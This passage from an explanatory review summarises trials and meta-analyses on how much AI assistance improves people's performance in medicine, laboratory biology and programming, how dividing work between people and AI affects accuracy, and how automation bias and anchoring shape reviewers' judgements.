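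This study tested neither of the steps at which Bean and colleagues found losses. The researchers wrote the patients' messages themselves, so they could not observe what real patients leave out, and nobody had to act on the replies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think a longer conversation would help the models further by clearing up ambiguities. That is plausible, but users in the 2024 trial could send as many messages as they liked and still did poorly.

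A better interface might help users more than a better model. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google's health app offered to 5,960 adults in the US. The trial compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent that follows a set structure to prepare the user for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health context than the chatbot's, and about as safe. People who used the agents were also more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

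More comprehensive conversations should reduce the loss that occurs when users leave out information. But the trial compared chatbots with each other, and its evidence from users is how they felt immediately afterwards. Users can feel positive about a chatbot that has not helped them. In the earlier trial by Bean and colleagues, GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they were no better at choosing the level of care and worse at identifying conditions. Neither of the newer studies compares the decisions people make with and without a 2026 model, so neither shows whether the gap has closed.

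### Uplift studies

The trial by Bean and colleagues is an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much an AI system improves people's performance. Researchers usually decide at random who gets the AI, because people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't. The control group normally keeps its access to the internet. These studies therefore measure how much AI helps people who can already search the internet, which may be much less than it would help people with no other resources.

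Uplift can be a difference in percentage points, as in the X-ray example, or a ratio. If p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate without it, then

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

The risk ratio and the odds ratio are similar when success is rare, but the odds ratio is further from 1 when success is common. An increase in the success rate from 40% to 60% gives a risk ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 2.25.

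Much of the interest in uplift comes from concern about misuse. Language models now outscore experts on many written tests of biology, and governments and AI companies want to know whether the models could help untrained people do dangerous work.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a trial by the nonprofit Active Site that measured uplift in a working laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked on five practical tasks in 39 four-hour sessions during the summer of 2025. Half had access only to the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group, and the staff who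 assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

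The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 2. It is therefore good evidence against a huge effect, but weak evidence that there was no effect.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was on a task that 68.8% of that group completed, against 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). The researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, with an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1.

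People with language models also got further through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 intermediate steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because the steps follow one another, an early lead carries over to later ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. The researchers' statistical model, which accounts for the order of the steps, puts the probability that language models helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

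Participants seem to have had trouble getting good help from the models. Those who used them more were no more likely to succeed at the task on which the groups differed most, and 40% never uploaded a photograph. The models also often made errors on one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video can show a manual skill better than text can.

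Between the second and eighth weeks, people with language models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions of biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts).

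| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast of 27% implied about 21 successes among the people with language models, but there were four. Superforecasters came closest to the actual rates, and virologists were furthest away. But the virologists mostly misjudged how well novices would do in general. Their median forecasts imply that language models would multiply the success rate by 1.3, which is close to what the pooled analysis found, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

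After learning the results, most forecasters still expected progress, but not much. Their median prediction for the success rate of the group with language models was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These numbers could easily be too low. Parry and colleagues point out that models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, although that doesn't necessarily mean that novices' success rates will too.

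### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much greater uplift on tasks that people did entirely at a computer. The study tested 57 novices across eight biosecurity-related benchmarks. Ten without a technical background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without language models. The other 47, who could program, did longer coding tasks either with or without the models. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

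Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. On a virology test, novices scored 27.7% with language models and 5.1% without them, while experts with internet access but no AI scored 22.2%. Novices with language models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

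Even so, the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. On these tests, at least, novices seem to have rejected or altered many correct answers.

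People working with language models scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers took this as a sign that working together helps on more open-ended tasks. However, a few participants found questions from this benchmark posted online in full. The researchers ended this part of the study early to limit the effect, but the result is still less reliable than most of the study's other results.

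Both studies used models from about mid-2025, so the models' ability can't explain the difference between the results. One explanation is that the written questions already contained all the information a model needed. Unlike the people seeking medical advice, a novice could paste in a question without having to decide which details to mention. In the laboratory, participants had to describe what they had done and seen, and someone without training may not know which observations matter.

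The final product also differed. At a computer, it was an answer or a piece of code, which the model could supply in full. In the laboratory, a correct answer was useful only if the participant could carry it out by hand. The main laboratory result also required success on every core task, so poor advice from the models on one task could keep participants from succeeding even if the models had helped them with the others.

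This is consistent with the one computer benchmark on which language models didn't help. Participants scored 53.4% with the models and 58.2% without them, a difference that was not significant. Both groups received the key research paper at the start, so there was less for the models to find. But the result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

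### Experienced programmers

Uplift can also be negative for people who are already good at their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

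The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. They found S = +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. Beforehand, the programmers had expected such a task to take 76 minutes with AI. After finishing the study, they believed that it had taken 80. Experts in economics and machine learning who read a description of the study predicted 61 and 62 minutes.

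The programmers in METR's trial described each task before the coin flip, so using AI could not change what counted as a task. Many other field studies count lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase without more useful work getting done. In laboratory experiments, AI has made programmers much faster, by 56% in one case, but that experiment used a simple, self-contained exercise. The programmers in METR's trial worked on projects that averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

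Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They don't claim that AI slows programmers down in general. Fewer than half of the participants had used Cursor before, and a programmer who knows a project less well might gain more from AI. The more lasting result is probably that people with direct experience of the tools misjudged how the tools affected their speed by about 40 percentage points.

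The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning programmers (the interval runs from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). METR believes the real gains are probably larger, because the programmers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to take part.

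Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another didn't finish any of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Time had also become harder to measure because many programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

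Other ways of estimating the gain give much higher figures. METR (2026) estimated from the January 2026 transcripts of seven of its technical staff that Claude Code, a programming agent, sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the real uplift, because people choose to use an agent on the tasks that suit it.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately how AI changed their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median increase in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. The two can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that matter little. For example, a researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer without it, but that the project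 hardly needed.

Even the figures for value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them, and concluded that both were overstating the increase.

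## How the division of work between person and AI changes the result

Most people in those uplift studies could use AI however they liked. Workplaces more often set the arrangement in advance, including who looks at a case first, what the AI shows and who makes the final decision. The same staff and model can do well under one arrangement and badly under another.

### Six ways to divide the work

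Most human-AI configurations are versions or combinations of these six:

- The AI advises and a person decides. Epic's sepsis model alerts a doctor, who chooses whether to order tests.
- The AI gives a second reading. A doctor writes down a diagnosis, compares it with the AI's and may revise it.
- The AI sorts cases. Software scores mammograms (breast X-rays) for risk, and the score determines how many radiologists read each one.
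- A person approves each action. A programming agent proposes a command and waits until the programmer allows it.
- A person monitors and steps in. A safety driver sits in a self-driving test car and takes over if something goes wrong.
- A person audits afterwards. Google's system screened patients' eyes in India, and specialists later regraded a sample of the photographs.

How the work is divided determines which of the AI's errors a person can correct. Someone who approves each action can stop a mistake before it takes effect, but has to review every action. An auditor reviews far fewer cases, but does so afterward, when mistakes may already have harmed someone.

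### When a better model makes a worse team

Suppose the AI gives an answer and a person either keeps or changes it. The share of final answers that are right is

T = p·a + (1 − p)·r.

Here p is the AI's accuracy, a is the chance that the final answer is right when the AI is right, and r is the chance that the final answer is right when the AI is wrong.

In a hypothetical office, an AI model is right 85% of the time. Staff keep 95% of its right answers and correct 60% of its wrong ones, so the team's accuracy is T = 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.8975, almost five percentage points higher than the model's alone.

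The office then buys a model that is right 90% of the time. Its mistakes are harder to spot, and staff have come to trust it. They now keep 97% of its right answers but correct only 10% of its wrong ones, so the team's accuracy is T = 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.883. This is lower than the team's accuracy with the old model, and lower than the new model's accuracy alone.

A person improves on the AI only if they correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones, which means

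(1 − p)·r > p·(1 − a).

Improving on the AI's answers gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to change by mistake. With the 90% model, staff who make 3% of its right answers wrong would have to correct more than 27% of its wrong ones to raise overall accuracy. If a model is right 99% of the time, even a person who corrects every mistake lowers overall accuracy if they also make more than about 1% of its right answers wrong.

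The formula counts all errors equally, so a team with a lower T can be preferable if it corrects the dangerous errors. It also leaves out the time people spend checking. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers people who can either accept a recommendation quickly or solve the problem themselves, which takes more effort. A less accurate model can then be more useful if it is dependable on a larger group of cases, which people can safely leave unchecked.

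Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe another way a team can lose accuracy. If a doctor and an AI both rely on the same shadow in an X-ray, the AI's agreement adds little, so a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation gives the shadow too much weight.

One mathematical model represents the person's evidence and the AI's as two numbers, ℓ_H and ℓ_A. The sign of each number shows which of two answers the evidence favours, and the size shows how strongly. The person weights these numbers and adds them, as w_H·ℓ_H + w_A·ℓ_A, then chooses the answer that the total favours. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who chose the weights correctly, allowing for overlap, would never do worse on average than they or the AI would alone.

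Double-counting does little damage by itself. Under the paper's formula, a person who is 84% accurate alone drops to about 83% when paired with an AI that is 72% accurate and has no evidence of its own. This is about the most the person can lose without giving the AI's evidence more than full weight.

Giving the AI too little weight can reduce accuracy more when the AI is stronger. Kong and colleagues applied their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI raised their accuracy by 21 points, but they gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people using it. In a simulation, weighting the evidence properly recovered about 2.6 points for GPT-4o and almost nothing for Llama.

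### What experiments on combinations have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review reports the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

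People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI:

| Experiments | Team compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

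In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

One set of experiments in the review used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and people with AI 69%. When classifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

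The formula for T shows how much the two groups must have differed. To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, people had to correct at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the hotel reviews, people must have changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. If they corrected half of its errors, they must have changed about a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones.

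The review has a slight bias against teams, because the better of two measured scores tends to be inflated by chance. A more important limitation is that a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

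*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer review by the same researchers, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the data. As of October 2026, it included 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second comparison uses only 171 effects from 54 experiments, because most studies didn't measure how the AI performed alone. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks this gap to g = −0.20.

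Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in the 2024 review. The researchers treat these patterns as ideas to test in future experiments, since the studies differed in many other ways and they did not correct for the number of comparisons. They also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

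Evidence from medicine is more limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. In the two that reported combined scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions, language models raised clinicians' scores by 4.9 points. In the two that measured diagnostic or interpretive accuracy, clinicians with AI were 1.59 times as accurate, but the interval (0.08 to 32.74) is so wide that this figure is almost meaningless. Clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone.

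Some teams of people and AIs get better results than the AIs alone. In a question-answering experiment reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people alone answered slightly more than a third of questions correctly, and a randomly chosen AI answered a little over half. Picking the best AI on the team for each question, with hindsight, would have given about three quarters, but the teams scored 81.7%. People rejected both AI answers in only 7.7% of cases, so they contributed mainly by choosing between the AIs. To beat the hindsight figure, they also had to find some correct answers that neither AI had given.

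### AI first or doctor first

Changing whether the doctor or the AI looks at a case first doesn't require a new model. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 US doctors, nearly all of them in internal medicine. Because an earlier trial had found that doctors using a language model did worse than the model alone, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and to criticise each suggested diagnosis.

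The doctors worked on up to six written cases based on real patients. In the AI-first group, they read the model's analysis before giving their own answers. In the doctor-first group, they answered using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could then revise their answers. Graders scored the answers without knowing where each one came from.

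| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% interval from −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Neither order did better or significantly worse than AI alone.

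In the doctor-first group, the AI's input improved these key decisions in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. The model also tended to follow what the doctor had written, even though it had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of doctor-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. A second opinion influenced by the first is less likely to catch its mistakes. Developers could prevent this by having the model finish its own analysis before it receives the doctor's.

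The trial had no group of doctors who reconsidered their answers without AI, so some of the doctor-first group's improvement may have come from a second look. The score for AI alone comes from only 30 responses. The cases came with the history, examination and test results already written up, so the trial left out the step at which users in Bean and colleagues' trial lost much of the benefit.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

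In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to one in which AI sorted the mammograms first. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

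*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results, on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

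| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI-supported screening, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided before the trial to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could show that it raised this rate by less than 20%, and it met that test. The difference of 11 interval cancers could be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases".

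The sensitivity figures also need careful interpretation. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Most of the extra cancers found at screening would therefore probably not have been found otherwise within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and detecting either kind raises the measured sensitivity.

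Even so, MASAI is good evidence for this configuration, because it followed real patients for two years and counted their cancers. The configuration may have worked partly because one radiologist still read the mammogram when the AI wrongly gave a woman a low score, which limited the damage from losing the second reading. The trial can't separate the effect of the AI's sorting from that of the marks it put on the images. It also had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist was necessary.

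### The case for removing the human

If AI alone is more accurate than a person and AI working together, keeping the person involved means accepting extra mistakes. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues make this argument about the cognitive parts of medicine, such as diagnosis, in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026). They write, as quoted by Medical Economics, that keeping humans in the loop to correct AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect AI to work autonomously in some areas of care by 2030.

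The arithmetic and much of the evidence support letting AI work alone. In the 2024 review, teams of people and AI did clearly worse than AI alone where AI alone outperformed people alone. As models improve, it becomes harder for a person to add anything. Doctors' errors are also common. In a reply that the physician Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite an estimate that US doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. They compare keeping the doctor to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

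Wachter agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it receives a well-prepared set of facts, and that doctors may get in the way. But he thinks patients often don't know which facts matter, and cites the trial by Bean and colleagues. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that its participants were passing on someone else's symptoms. They argue that someone who really had the worst headache of their life would say so.

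That is a fair criticism of the trial, although a real patient may still not realise that it matters how suddenly the headache began. Their counter-evidence has a similar weakness. In the study they cite, experts rated Google's medical chatbot AMIE far above doctors at drawing out a patient's complaint (97% favourable ratings against 50%), but the patients were actors.

Better evidence comes from a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. Doctors then saw the patients and could look at the AI's recommendations, but their own were still worse. This shows that AI can gather what it needs from real patients, at least through a structured chat. The study is weaker evidence that doctors made good advice worse, because they may not have read the AI's recommendations.

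The argument also generalizes too quickly from the teams that researchers have tested to all possible teams. In nearly all the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision on every case. The results are a strong reason to avoid that arrangement where AI is better than people, but they provide little evidence about giving people only the cases or parts of the work they are good at.

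Two of the essay's four authors also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist, and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care provider. According to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), he has written that the company's mission was to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's core cognitive work. Doctors have an interest too. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the American Medical Association (AMA) insists doctors remain central to patient care.

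### Accountability

One reason to keep a person involved is that somebody must answer for mistakes. epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that regulation and liability assume a supervising human and that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician. Some laws also require human oversight.

These are real obstacles to removing doctors today, but they don't show that a doctor should check every answer. A hospital or developer can accept liability for a system without anyone reviewing each case, much as a manufacturer is liable for its products. In the hypothetical office with the 90% model, human review results in 17 fewer right answers in every 1,000, so adding a reviewer like that to give injured people someone to blame would make injuries more likely.

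Accountability requires that somebody can find out what went wrong, compensate the person harmed, and change or stop the system. Audits and incident investigations can serve those purposes without having a person make the final decision in each case. Until someone has clearly taken responsibility for these tasks, removing the doctor could leave patients with nobody to turn to.

### Unusual cases

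An AI that is better than people on average can still be much worse on some cases. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) reports 455 image recognition trials in which the AI's confidence was at or below 45%. The AI was right in only 47 of them, while people who had to accept or reject its answers judged 85% of them correctly. Letting the AI handle the cases where it is confident and passing the rest to people can therefore work better than relying on either alone.

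Passing uncertain cases to a person only works if the AI's confidence drops when a case is unusual. A rare disease that looks like a common one can lead the AI to make a confident mistake, which it would never pass on. A doctor who sees every patient might catch it, although people are also poor at spotting rare problems. Keeping a person for unusual cases is therefore justified only if that person catches them, so r must be measured separately on those cases.

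*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial of 31,301 women that compared standard double reading with a system in which AI could declare a mammogram normal without a human reader. The AI did this for mammograms with risk scores of 1 to 7, about 70% of the total, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Each woman's images went through both methods.

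In a screening trial, AI cleared some women without a human reading, and radiologists read the remaining images with its help. Radiologists' workload fell by 64%, and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 15%, more than the trial's limit. The AI could not recall women itself, so the additional recalls came from the images that radiologists read with its help. The rise in cancers found is a net figure, so the AI may still have cleared some images in which standard readers would have found cancer.

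### Evidence that would justify removal

Someone who wants to remove the human should compare the AI alone with the best practical team of person and AI, using the kinds of cases and the information the AI will have in use. This comparison needs a large study. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 88.3% accuracy, it would take about 5,200 cases in each of two separate groups. Everett and colleagues had 30 AI responses, which were enough for their purpose but far too few for this comparison.

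Estimating the rate of rare disasters requires even more cases. If an AI makes no fatal mistake in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. An AI that makes no fatal mistake in 3,000 cases could therefore have a true rate of about one death per thousand cases.

Evaluations should also measure what happens to patients. Ranji urges caution in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, his response to the essay, based on medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. The AMIE ratings and the study of 461 visits both measure experts' judgments of how well the AI or doctor did, not whether patients recovered. MASAI's two-year count of interval cancers is closer to a patient outcome, but it does not measure deaths.

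Human review can be removed in stages. A clinic could let AI clear the lowest-risk cases, have specialists audit a random sample of them, and extend this to higher-risk cases only if the audit results are good. The sample should include cases the AI rated with high confidence, since auditing only low-confidence cases would miss high-confidence errors.

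## How reviewers' cognitive biases affect outcomes

An audit of an AI's work depends on the auditors' judgement, and seeing the AI's answer can change that judgement. Automation bias makes people too ready to accept the answer. Anchoring pulls a later judgement towards the first value or answer a person saw, whether it came from a machine or another person. Algorithm aversion, by contrast, leads people to discount advice because a machine gave it. These tendencies can occur together. For example, a doctor may think poorly of an AI's estimate and still drift towards it.

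### How to measure each bias

To measure automation bias, researchers have people judge cases alone and then with the AI, and count how often wrong advice overturns a right first answer. The rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a reviewer judges 200 cases and is right about 150 of them at first, and the AI is wrong about 20 of those 150. If the reviewer switches to the AI's wrong answer 8 times, that is 40% of the cases where such a switch was possible (8 of 20), but 4% of all cases (8 of 200). The 40% measures how often the reviewer gives in to wrong advice. The 4% also depends on how often the AI is wrong, so it would fall with a better model even if the reviewer became no more careful.

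Neither rate covers omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because the AI didn't flag it.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure anchoring by how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI estimates 20%, and the pathologist then changes their estimate to 30%, the weight of advice is (30 − 40) / (20 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is negative if they moved away from the advice, and undefined if the advice matched their first estimate.

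A high weight isn't necessarily a bias, because good advice deserves more weight. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

w = σ_P² / (σ_P² + σ_AI²),

where σ_P and σ_AI are the standard deviations of the person's and the AI's errors. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the AI's errors are typically half as large as the person's, it is 0.8, and if they are twice as large, it is 0.2. Someone who always gives advice a weight of 0.5 therefore relies too much on a poor AI and too little on a good one.

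Researchers test for algorithm aversion by giving two groups identical advice, telling one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a person. People show algorithm aversion if they follow the advice less when they think an AI produced it, and algorithm appreciation if they follow it more. Asking people what they think of AI is no substitute, because their opinions may not match their behaviour.

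### Pathologists and tumour cells

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measured automation bias and anchoring in 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false result if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with the help of an AI's estimates. In both rounds, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

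The AI was a working model rather than a simulation. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because some came from datasets it hadn't trained on.

The researchers counted reversals using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one type of DNA sequencing requires. An estimate was right if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, a participant switched from the right side to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was, which gives the study's automation bias rate of 7%. Because this rate includes all 560 estimates, the rate must be higher among cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong.

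The AI also led participants to switch from the wrong side to the right one 29 times. Harmful reversals outnumbered helpful ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

Even so, the estimates' average distance from the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Combining two imperfect estimates often cancels out part of their errors, and most of these improvements don't involve crossing the threshold. If the true value is 60% and the AI moves someone's estimate from 80% to 68%, the error shrinks from 20 points to 8, but both estimates are above the 25% threshold. The average error is the better measure if a laboratory needs the percentage itself. If it only needs to know whether a sample qualifies for sequencing, the reversals matter more, and they don't show that the AI helped.

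For anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

|final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|).

The average was 0.51. A statistical model gave a similar result, with a weight of 0.55 on the participant's own first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. The paper cites earlier research showing that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, so the AI seems to have had a strong influence.

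These figures probably overstate reliance on the AI, however, because no group repeated the task without it. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and this formula counts any change as reliance. Someone who went from 40% to 60% after the AI said 20% would score 0.33, despite moving away from the advice. The statistical model has a related problem. Even if a pathologist ignored the AI, their second estimates would resemble the AI's because both would be related to the true value. Some of the 38 harmful reversals may also be due to ordinary inconsistency.

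Time pressure didn't make harmful reversals more common. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases this could easily be chance. Reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.017). Some of that increase may have been sensible, because the participants' own estimates were worse when they had to hurry.

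More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up the study's four bands of experience, a difference of 0.18 between people with under 5 years and people with over 15, though only two participants were in the lowest band. Each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.03 less reliance, while each extra point in the AI-assisted estimate was associated with 0.08 more. The link with AI-assisted confidence may run in either direction, because people may feel surer of an answer when the AI agrees with it. Lower reliance is not always an advantage, as experienced pathologists may also ignore the AI when it is right.

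### The same advice with a different label

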